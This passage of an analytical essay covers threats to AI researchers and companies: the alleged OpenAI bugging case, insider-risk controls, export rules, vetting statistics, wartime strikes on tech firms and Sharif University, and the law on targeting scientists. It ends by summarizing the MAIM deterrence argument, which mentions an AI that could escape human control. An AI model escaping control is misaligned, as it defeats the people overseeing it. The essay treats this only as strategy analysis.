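Prosecutors in San Francisco have used the heavier charges before. In 2019 they accused two former Twitter employees and a third man of helping the Saudi government spy on its critics (Fortune, 2019). A jury convicted one of the employees in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. The other had left for Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial. In January 2026 another jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China.

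### What is known of a Saudi role

Most of the evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from prosecutors' arguments for keeping Alfozan in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a memo they filed in October. The memo quotes frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him the kingdom was starting an AI initiative and asked him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", which mentioned finding an apartment and a job for his wife.

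This is good evidence that someone powerful in Saudi Arabia was trying to recruit him and that he intended to go. But it is legal to offer an engineer a job, and AI companies constantly recruit from one another. The messages reporters have quoted contain no request for OpenAI's secrets. Waiting for his stock to vest suggests that he was planning a career move, though he could have been spying as well.

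The travel arrangements are more suspicious. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and baby son, and that a Saudi military officer booked them another flight after the airline cancelled the first. The defence replies that the officer is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she plans to return, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) ("The OpenAI conference room bugging case"), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting.

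The Saudi government also offered to pay a share of his bail that the judge called "possibly limitless", according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The offer is stronger evidence of flight risk than of espionage. In Oregon, the Saudi consulate paid bail for a student who was charged with manslaughter and not suspected of spying, and he disappeared in 2017 shortly before his trial.

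The recordings are the strongest part of the case. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings from September, many of which touched on possible trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that at least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government, and that he had sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content. If a jury accepts this evidence, it will be hard to believe that he made the recordings by accident, but the evidence would not show that anyone else received them. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

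### The court filings since October

Federal magistrate judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he saw a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 17 November the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, set the trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Anthropic's Claude.

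The defence then asked Tse to reconsider bail in a motion that said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC. Prosecutors answered that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. On 24 November Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and the court set a hearing for 3 December.

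Senior officials had treated the case as espionage from the start. In the Department of Justice announcement, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said it underscored why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a national security prerogative. The local US Attorney mentioned people who "seek to steal our technology", though he had not charged Alfozan with that crime. Two days later, a commentary on the conservative site HotAir was headlined *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The officials' statements were an attempt at securitization, and they persuaded part of the audience long before a jury could consider the much narrower charge.

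### Getting access through an executive

A foreign intelligence service that can get close to one of a company's leaders doesn't need an employee inside it, and vetting new engineers doesn't reduce that risk. Press reports have described an approach by Chinese intelligence to the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. Beijing has denied it. If the approach happened, it was probably meant to gain access more than technical know-how. A chief executive can't reproduce a chip's design from memory, but he knows what customers have ordered, what the company will sell next and what officials have told him about export controls.

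### What the companies do

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted some of the practices of intelligence agencies and hired former agency staff. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. It has also advertised for investigators of insider risk, the danger that employees will steal or leak something.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek's success. The company required fingerprint scans for some rooms, kept sensitive technology on offline computers, and let staff discuss certain projects only with colleagues it had approved for those projects. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a system that grants temporary access to sensitive resources and can require more than one person to approve that access.

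In May 2025, Anthropic published a report describing the security standard it had adopted for its most capable model. The standard included more than 100 controls, among them a rule that two people must authorize access to model weights and a limit on how quickly data can leave the company's network. These controls mainly protect the weights, which are slow to copy because the file is very large. They do much less to protect knowledge that a person could pass on in conversation. Anthropic also stated that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state had compromised, so it did not then claim to be able to stop the kind of person Sexton's headline describes.

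In the securities filing for its 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic warns investors about people who use false identities and about pressure on staff. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, so the warning does not show that either problem is common at Anthropic. But false identities are a problem elsewhere, and American courts have convicted people who helped North Korean workers use stolen names to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had been using Claude to get such jobs and to do the work.

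Closing off projects from one another can slow research. The Manhattan Project's scientists complained about this effect of secrecy between groups, and an AI researcher who cannot learn about another team's failed experiment may repeat it. Closing off projects also concentrates knowledge of the whole project in a few managers, as happened in Iran's weapons program, which makes them more attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

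*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. The economic reason for this is sound, since a company bears only part of the damage if a rival state steals its model and so will tend to spend less on security than the country would want. Companies also cannot see what intelligence agencies know about a job applicant. But a government that helps decide who may work at a private company can also use that power against a company it dislikes.

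### Are foreign researchers a danger or an asset?

In March 2026 the Pentagon pointed to Anthropic's employees with ties to China in court papers defending its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. That decision grew out of a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon therefore had a reason to look for further arguments, and its concern about staff may not have driven the decision.

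The concern about spying is reasonable. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese officials can also pressure an engineer through relatives who still live in China, whatever the engineer wants. Other critics have called on AI companies to hire American citizens.

An OpenAI official has taken the opposite position, calling the company's foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and saying they should gain citizenship faster. OpenAI benefits from easier immigration, but the description is fair, since American AI research relies heavily on graduates of Chinese universities, most of whom have stayed in the United States.

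Citizenship is a poor test of loyalty. The Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 was an American citizen. So was Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York, who gave the Soviet Union information from Los Alamos. A 2021 study by the Cato Institute, which favours more immigration, counted 1,485 people who had spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 583 (39%) were born in the United States. Foreign-born people were heavily over-represented, making up 60% of the spies but never more than about 14% of the population. Even so, foreign-born spies were a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of immigrants in the country.

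Faster citizenship would make researchers more likely to stay, because a person on a work visa who loses their job can also lose the right to live in the country. It would do little to stop foreign governments from coercing them, since a naturalized American's parents may still live in Shanghai or Riyadh.

A citizens-only hiring rule would also usually be illegal. American law generally forbids larger employers from rejecting permanent residents and refugees for not being citizens, or anyone because of national origin, unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had discriminated against non-citizens while trying to comply with export rules.

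### Deemed exports

Export controls already limit what some foreign employees may learn. Under the American rule on deemed exports, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Discussing the technology or showing it on a screen can count as sharing. A company that would need a licence to send the technology to China also needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer in California.

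The rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. It exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status or asylum. If two Chinese citizens work at the same company, one with a green card and the other on a work visa, only the one on the visa needs a licence, although their relatives in China may be equally exposed to pressure.

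The rule has large gaps for AI work. It covers some technology for designing and making advanced chips but exempts published information and most university research intended for publication. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list of controlled technology, and in May it announced it would rescind that measure and not enforce it. Even that measure covered only the weights, not what researchers know about training a model. A company can probably explain most of its training methods to a Chinese or Saudi employee without a licence, although this tacit knowledge is what makes a frontier researcher valuable to another state.

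Officials could extend the list to cover training methods, but they would have to define them precisely enough for an engineer to know when an informal conversation counts as an export. Chinese researchers already face this problem because their country's technology rules are vague. A broad definition would also require licences for a large part of the workforce at American companies, which would probably then hire fewer people who needed one.

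### Risk-based vetting

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that American laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers and still protect national security if they vet staff according to risk. The depth of a check would depend mainly on how much harm a person could do in a particular job. Someone with access to model weights would be vetted much more closely than someone designing a sales website, and a foreign passport alone would not disqualify either of them.

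This is more sensible than excluding whole nationalities, but because spies are rare, even an accurate check can flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and a check that is right 99% of the time about both spies and innocent people. It will almost certainly flag the spy, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 innocent employees. Each of the eleven people flagged therefore has only about a 9% chance of being the spy.

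If a company screened 1,000 employees, one of them a spy, with a check that was right 90% of the time, it would flag about 100 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person was the spy would be below 1%. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical lie detector test of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If the threshold for failing were raised so that only 39 innocent people failed, eight of the spies would pass.

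The mistakes would fall mostly on foreign employees if the check relied on foreign travel, relatives and contacts. If 300 of the 1,000 employees were foreign, nearly all of the ten innocent people under suspicion would be among them, or about 3% of the foreign staff. If the company repeated the check every year and made new mistakes each time, about 15% of its innocent foreign staff would come under suspicion within five years. Most would tell their friends, some of whom would be considering jobs in the United States.

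Vetting by risk reduces the problem by checking fewer people. If 100 employees have access to the most valuable secrets and the company checks only them, a 99% accurate check flags about one innocent person. If the spy is among the 100, a flagged person is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is a reasonable basis for an investigation. But this works only if the company can keep its secrets among those 100 people, so vetting depends on the locked rooms and access limits described above.

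The OpenAI case raises doubts about the proposal. Alfozan worked on the product team, and prosecutors accuse him of recording meetings he had no authority to attend. A system that ranked employees by their official access might have given him only a light check. A deeper check might have found the messages about a job in Saudi Arabia, but many innocent foreign engineers hear from people at home who want them back. A staff member discovered the recorder in the room. Searching rooms doesn't require guessing which employee is disloyal, and it works equally well when the spy is a citizen.

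A second check can also help, provided it uses different evidence. Another test with 99% accuracy would clear almost all of the ten innocent people and almost never clear the spy. But if both tests flag people for the same reason, such as having a cousin in a foreign ministry, the second will repeat the first one's mistakes. Automated screening is likely to have this weakness. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports on a plan to have AI screen Pentagon-funded university researchers. Experts warned that AI may misunderstand research partnerships, and that this confusion could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgment.

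If vetting flags ten researchers and one is a spy, the harm to the company depends on how it responds. A private conversation and some discreet checking would take up an afternoon of each researcher's time and may identify the spy. If the company suspends all ten, it loses their work, and their colleagues learn to avoid foreign contacts or hide them. The China Initiative had a similar effect at American universities, where many scientists who hadn't been accused of anything gave up Chinese collaborations. A security team is more likely to learn that a foreign official has approached an engineer if the engineer can report it without risking his job.

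## AI company staff as threatened and physical targets

Fingerprint scanners and vetting protect a company's secrets, but not its employees outside work. In 2026 Iran warned the staff of 18 companies to leave their workplaces, an air strike damaged an Iranian university's AI center, and American prosecutors accused a Russian of stalking people who worked for a defence software company. All three cases grew out of the wars in Iran and Ukraine. There is no sign that anyone was in danger for knowing how to build a frontier model.

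### Iran's threat to 18 companies

On 31 March 2026, a month into the second war, Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of companies whose facilities it said it would attack. According to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026), the list named twelve American technology companies (Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir), three manufacturers (Boeing, GE and Tesla), the bank JP Morgan, Spire Solution and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. The Guard told the companies' employees to leave work at once and anyone living within a kilometre of the facilities to evacuate. It said it would hit one facility for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8 pm Tehran time the next day.

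The Guard's stated reason was that American technology and AI companies were "the main element in designing and tracking terror targets", according to the translation in Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East*. The accusation had some basis, since Engadget mentions reports that the United States used Anthropic's AI in its first air strikes of the war and that Israel used a new AI platform to follow Iranian officials. But the list omits Anthropic and includes a bank and a maker of printers, so it reads more like a list of famous American companies with offices in the Gulf.

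Iran had already struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in the first days of March, Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. RUSI, a British defence research institute, judged in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran very probably meant to hit them. Soon afterwards the Iranian news agency Tasnim published an earlier list of "legitimate targets", which did include Amazon.

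Events after 31 March are partly disputed. On 1 April, Iranian missiles hit the headquarters of Bahrain's main telecoms company, a site that hosts Amazon equipment, and started fires, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). Amazon was not among the 18 companies (The New Arab, *Iran just threatened to attack US companies*, 2026). The next day the Guard claimed to have struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Dubai's government called the Oracle claim "fake news" (Ata and Hilotin, *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*). Two days later, debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the front of Oracle's Dubai building but hurt nobody, according to The Tribune's *UAE*.

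A ceasefire began around 8 April but did not last. On 21 July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

The confirmed strikes hit buildings and machines. The Guard threatened all employees of the 18 companies, whatever their jobs, and did not suggest that losing any of them would slow American AI. The threat therefore falls outside Jordan and Whitlark's definition of scientist targeting, which requires that the attacker aim to stop a rival from acquiring weapons. It was closer to an ordinary wartime threat against an enemy's suppliers.

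### The strike on Sharif University

In late March the Guard also threatened universities. It said the United States and Israel had hit two Iranian universities, and declared American and Israeli universities in the region legitimate targets until it had struck two in return (Times Higher Education's *Iran attack threat prompts US universities to take precautions* (2026)). Early on 6 April an air strike hit Iran's leading engineering school, Sharif University of Technology in Tehran.

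In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed the United States and Israel for the strike on the university, which he said had destroyed servers and decades of research data at its Information and Communication Technology Center. Hearst (2026), in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, reports that he also described an AI center whose staff had spent two years training models in Persian. A student who worked there said it had no military connection. According to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), the university's data center supported Iran's AI platform. An economics professor told the Associated Press that Sharif was "a purely academic institution" (Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026)). Hearst found no reports of casualties.

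Neither the United States nor Israel has claimed the strike or given a reason for it. Israel did explain its attack on another university, Imam Hossein, which the Guard runs. It said it had destroyed wind tunnels, a chemistry center and an engineering center there because Iran used them to develop weapons (Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards*).

The United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned Sharif over alleged help to military and nuclear organizations, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). A student newsletter at another Tehran university said that the damaged parts of the campus included drone research. Ramezani (2026) writes in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* that the strike also destroyed an institute that the United States had sanctioned over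 alleged links to drones. If these accounts are right, the drone work is a likelier reason for the attack than the Persian language models. But the computing center may have been a target in its own right, since the same servers could have supported both kinds of work.

Many Iranian academics think the purpose was to hold back Iranian science in general. Iran's science ministry says the war hit more than 30 institutions, and a British association of Middle East scholars counted at least 16 with damage. These included the Pasteur Institute, a public health laboratory that is hard to explain as a weapons site. A digital rights specialist quoted by The Boston Globe thought Sharif probably had a military role, but said everything in Iran has one and there would always be an excuse.

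Iran's first vice-president said after the strike that the country's knowledge is not "embedded in concrete". Waldinger's findings on bombed German departments support this claim, but an AI center depends more on its machines than those departments did, and sanctions will make servers much harder for Iran to replace than buildings.

### The indictment over Palantir employees

A federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, on 17 November 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*). He faces charges of conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking, and fraud with identity documents. The court papers do not name the company whose employees he allegedly followed, but Bloomberg and NBC News identified it as Palantir (Maxwell, 2026, *Russian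 National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*). Ukraine uses Palantir's software in its war with Russia.

D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November. He remains in custody, and his next hearing is on 17 December, according to court papers cited by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). Together, the charges carry up to 21 years in prison.

*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations. Prosecutors say that people who recruited D'iu online sent him profiles of Palantir employees, with their home addresses, relatives and "strengths and weaknesses". On 3 September he allegedly followed a woman for nearly 30 miles from Palantir's Palo Alto office, until she went to the police for help. He told the police he wanted to ask her on a date. The FBI says he received three cash payments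 of $15,000.

The public evidence for the stalking is stronger than the evidence that the Russian state ordered it. The local US Attorney said the allegations described a "state-sponsored operation" against the company over its help to Ukraine (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026)). D'iu told investigators that his handlers had given him the same reason and had said he was working for "the Motherland", but a stranger online can say that without working for any government. The FBI agent's affidavit, Wong's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), argues that the case fits Russian intelligence's habit of using criminals as proxies. Prosecutors will have to prove the link to a government to convict him of acting as a foreign agent. They may have more evidence than they have shown, because an affidavit for an arrest warrant only has to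 establish probable cause. One Justice Department official included the words "if proven" when he condemned the conduct (Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026)).

D'iu is not charged with planning to injure anyone. The stalking law also covers surveillance meant to harass or intimidate. Profiles like these could help with recruitment or blackmail as well as threats. The filings do not show whether he obtained any company data.

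If the allegations are true, whoever sent D'iu was interested in more than rare experts. Only one of the profiles Martin describes was of an executive, and nobody has suggested that the woman in the car had knowledge Palantir could not replace. A state that wants to frighten a company's workforce can target almost any employee. Even researchers who are easy to replace may therefore face some danger because of their employer's customers.

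### Deaths, and how a list of them can mislead

There is no public evidence that any state has killed someone for doing frontier AI research. An AI specialist who died in Iran in June 2025 was apparently not the target, since the explosion was at a building opposite his home. Hearst reports that an air strike on 22 March 2026 killed an associate professor of electrical engineering from Isfahan and his family. Nobody has established whether he was the target or, if so, why.

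Deaths and disappearances among scientists can look like a campaign even when there may not be one. In 2026 American officials began an inquiry into such cases among people who had worked in nuclear and aerospace research, after lists of about ten names circulated in the press. The lists included Nuno Loureiro, a fusion physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom a gunman killed in December 2025. Investigators identified the gunman as a former classmate of Loureiro's who had also attacked students at Brown University. He killed himself, so no court tested the case, but nothing about it pointed to a foreign state.

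A list of ten names means little without an estimate of how many such deaths to expect. In the United States, murder and suicide together kill about 20 in every 100,000 people each year. If 200,000 people work on sensitive nuclear and aerospace projects and die in these ways at only a third of the national rate, about 13 of them would die each year, or 40 in three years, not counting accidents and missing persons. Whoever compiles the list also decides after the fact whose job was sensitive enough to qualify, and a looser definition produces more names.

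Killings that are part of a deliberate campaign can be mistaken for ordinary deaths, as may have happened in some of the disputed Iranian cases. The number of names on a list cannot establish whether there was a campaign, so an inquiry has to look for patterns that chance would not produce, such as the same suspects or the same project in several cases.

### What the law allows

The law on killing a scientist depends first on whether there is an armed conflict. In peacetime, state agents who kill a researcher in another country commit murder under that country's law and violate its sovereignty. Human rights law forbids governments to take life arbitrarily, and in practice allows lethal force only when necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. A state may argue that it was defending itself against an imminent attack, but that argument would be very weak if the researcher was training a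 model that might have military uses in a few years.

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, also forbids the United States government to take part in assassination, but it does not define the word. The order binds only American officials, and a president could change it.

The law of armed conflict divides people into combatants and civilians. An enemy may attack members of the armed forces at almost any time, even off duty, unless they have surrendered, are too badly wounded to fight, or are medical or religious staff. It may not directly attack civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, in the words of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the basic distinction between civilians and combatants binds every state.

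In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published the best-known guidance on what counts as direct participation. An act must meet three conditions:

- it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property
- it causes that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of an operation that does
- its purpose is to help one side in the conflict against the other

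Designing or manufacturing weapons usually fails the second condition, because somebody else must later decide to use them. The experts the Red Cross consulted generally agreed that civilian weapons scientists are protected. Some doubted that this could hold in an extreme case where one person's expertise might decide a war, citing the nuclear scientists of the Second World War.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* is more permissive. Its factors for judging direct participation include how much an act contributes to the enemy's ability to fight, and it does not require a single causal step. The manual's test for civilians is what they do, so Frazier's statement that it defines scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants is too broad as a general rule. It lists work in a munitions factory far from the fighting as an example of an act that is not direct participation.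 Since 2023 it has also instructed commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the information they have indicates otherwise.

In a 1989 memorandum on what the American ban on assassination did not cover, the US Army lawyer Hays Parks argued that in wartime an enemy could lawfully attack civilian scientists who held key positions in a vital weapons program. He noted that more than 90% of the Manhattan Project's staff were civilians, and he thought their work had made them legitimate targets. Frazier appears to misread the memorandum, citing it as support for the view that killing such scientists would break the ban.

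Lawyers disagree mainly about a small group of civilians who are indispensable to a decisive weapon. Michael Schmitt of West Point's Lieber Institute, whom Frazier quotes, thinks judging each case separately can balance military needs and humanity better than a fixed formula. But the attacker makes the judgment, usually with secret evidence, and the person concerned cannot contest it.

### Three people under the same rules

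The simplest case is a weapons engineer who serves in the armed forces. During an armed conflict, the enemy may lawfully attack her even when she is not working. The attackers must still try to avoid harming civilians, and must call off the attack if they expect it to kill or injure too many for the military advantage it would bring. An attack on her home may therefore be unlawful if she lives in an apartment building with civilian neighbours. In peacetime, killing her is murder, just as it would be if she were a civilian.

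A civilian engineer at a company that supplies the military in wartime is much harder to classify. If she maintains accounting software for an army, she is clearly protected. If she sits with a military unit and adjusts a targeting system for that night's strikes, most lawyers would say she is taking a direct part in hostilities while she does it. Many real jobs fall between these. Suppose she fixes a fault in the same targeting system from an office in another country, without knowing how the army will use it. She would probably be protected under the Red Cross conditions, but an officer applying the American manual could argue that her contribution was large enough to count as direct participation.

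The Revolutionary Guard's threat does not pass any of these tests, because listing a company does not make its employees combatants. A data centre that runs a military targeting system can be a lawful target, which endangers the civilians inside even though they remain civilians. But the attacker needs evidence about that particular building. Ramezani cites the rule that, when in doubt, an army must presume that a normally civilian place such as a school is not in military use. Mayssoun Sukarieh of King's College London objects in Times Higher Education's *Iran ceasefire brings hope after university attacks ‘normalised’* (2026) that if links to military research are enough to make a university a target, every American and Israeli university is one too.

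Palantir's employees in California are outside the war in Ukraine, and Russia and the United States are not fighting each other. Peacetime law protects the employees, so the case against D'iu is an ordinary criminal prosecution.

A researcher who trains a general AI model at a private company is clearly a civilian. Others must adapt the model, an army must adopt it, and an officer must act on its output before anyone is harmed. Only reasoning like Parks's could undermine her protection, and then only during a war in which the model counted as a vital weapons program. Her own government could make that argument easier for an enemy if an official, perhaps seeking a larger budget, called frontier AI decisive for national survival, because the enemy's lawyers could quote the statement.

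### Frazier's proposals for protection

Frazier suggests three ways to protect AI experts. The government could run a program modelled on witness protection that provides guards and moves people in serious danger to a safer city. It could subsidize companies that protect their staff better. Or companies could set up channels for experts to report planned trips abroad, worrying messages and suspicious events to the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security.

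Frazier puts the annual cost of protecting a witness at a little over $80,000, which would come to $16 million for 200 people. He concedes that protecting people who refuse to become anonymous would cost more. Witness protection is cheap because witnesses give up their identities, while researchers want to keep their names, jobs and friends. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five employees. At $120,000 each, that is $600,000 a year for each researcher, or $120 million for 200. AI companies could easily pay this themselves, since it is about 0.2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Frazier notes that OpenAI was already advertising for an "executive protection operator".

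Choosing the 200 is a harder problem. Frazier recognizes that less famous experts at poorer companies are more exposed than well-known executives. The Palantir allegations suggest that an even wider group is at risk. A list of the most valuable researchers would probably have left out the woman who called the police, and no government could afford to guard everyone who works for a company with military customers.

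Cheaper measures would reach more people. Prosecutors say D'iu searched online for employees' home addresses. After a gunman killed a federal judge's son at her home, Congress passed a law in 2022 that lets American federal judges have such details removed from many websites. Congress could extend it to people who face a credible threat because of their work. Channels for sharing information with intelligence agencies are also good value, because the agencies may learn of a threat that a company cannot see. These channels would work better if agencies warned employees as well as collecting reports from them.

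Frazier says relocation must be voluntary because the US Constitution limits the government's power to interfere with where people live. But some researchers may find it hard to refuse. A researcher on a work visa may not feel free to turn down protection from the government that decides whether she can stay, and an employer might make acceptance a condition of working on its best model. Frazier acknowledges that gathering experts in a few cities could make them easier for an adversary to find.

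The greater danger is that protection turns into control. Frazier warns of this using the case of the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, on whom the government began keeping a file in 1929 and whom it arrested in 1940. Vavilov's case shows how a state can use what it records about a scientist, but his government never claimed to be protecting him. The physicist Andrei Sakharov is a closer parallel. His memoirs describe the armed guards the Soviet state assigned to him in the 1950s, while he was designing hydrogen bombs. The guards made no secret that they were there both to keep him alive and to prevent undesirable contacts.

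Frazier's information channels carry a milder form of the same risk. An expert who tells the FBI about a planned trip abroad gives it much the same information that a Chinese researcher must give officials to get permission to travel. The American expert would not need permission, but after a serious incident the government might be tempted to require it. To guard against abuse, Frazier wants transparency, clear accountability and advice from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The board had lost its quorum in January 2025, five months before he wrote, when President Trump dismissed three of its members. A safer program would let researchers withdraw at any time, delete the information it had collected about them, and keep travel notices away from the officials who decide on visas and prosecutions.

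## What these measures do to the AI rivalry and to open science

When a country starts to guard its AI researchers or stop them from travelling, a rival government has to guess why. If it guesses that the country is mobilizing, it has a reason to mobilize too, which extends the security dilemma to people.

### How restrictions could feed each other

Suppose that countries A and B are equally advanced in AI. Each has 100 leading researchers, who meet their counterparts at conferences, hire each other's students and gossip. Each government can use these contacts to estimate the other's progress to within three months. A cautious planner in either country therefore prepares for a rival three months ahead.

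After a leak, A forbids its researchers to travel without permission. B's officials notice that A's researchers have stopped coming to conferences. They might suspect a leak, but they might also suspect that A has found something important and is gathering its people to exploit it. They can't easily check, because the researchers who would have told them are at home. B can now estimate A's progress only to within nine months, so its planner prepares for a rival nine months ahead and recommends keeping B's researchers at home too. A then knows less about B's progress and sees that B is restricting travel, so it requires its junior staff to get permission as well. Both governments now fear that they are nine months behind, although they are still level.

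The figures are invented, but officials do value contacts for this reason. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She meant official talks, but researchers who discuss their work over dinner probably reveal more, at least about technical matters.

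Contacts help only if somebody pays attention. DeepSeek published its V3 paper about a month before American technology shares fell in January 2025, but few investors had taken much notice of it.

So far the spiral seems to have gone through about one round. China has restricted some of its AI researchers, but the United States has no exit rule for those in the private sector, and its visa charges and investigations had other causes. The two governments would disagree about who started it. An American official might point to the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008, and a Chinese official to October 2022, when the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some of them then quit their jobs in China.

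A second turn might start with proposals like those in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article on AI talent. The article argues that Western countries should not copy China's controls, but that they should consider "flight risk" when they hire and train people. For publicly funded training, it suggests cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and reports on later employment. These measures are far milder than taking a passport, but they would still restrict researchers, and the article proposes them in response to China's restrictions on its own.

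### What one researcher does to the gap

A simple count shows why recruiting a researcher usually achieves more than removing one. Both countries begin with 100.

| What happens to one of A's researchers | A | B | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves to B | 99 | 101 | 2 |
| She moves to a third country | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| She dies, goes to prison or can no longer work | 99 | 100 | 1 |
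| A forbids her to leave, and she keeps working | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If state B wants to overtake state A, hiring one of A's researchers helps it twice as much as harming her would, because A loses a researcher and B also gains one. Hiring her is also legal. But it sets A back relative to B by the same amount, so A has as much reason to resent recruitment as B has to try it.

The last row understates the effect of exit controls if the researcher was about to join B, because keeping her at home then prevents a change of two. But officials seldom know who is about to leave, and each researcher in B who decides not to come home to A because of the controls cancels out one who is kept there.

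However, head counts can badly mislead a government because they treat a star researcher's move the same as an average researcher's. Under the formula for research progress with an exponent of 0.3, one average researcher who moves from A to B slows A by 0.3% and speeds up B by 0.3%, which changes their relative position by about two days over a year. If each side has one star who is worth ten ordinary colleagues, and A's star moves to B, the change is about 20 days.

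When a researcher moves from A to B, A's remaining staff may still know most of what the researcher knew, so B can gain a great deal while A loses little. Counting only the gap between A and B also leaves out how much research is done in total. The death of one of A's researchers improves B's relative position by one researcher, but it also prevents work that B might have read, including work on how to keep AI systems under control.

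### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect states to go beyond hiring and confining people. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate them or escape human control. If each side expects sabotage, neither can safely try to build such an AI. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

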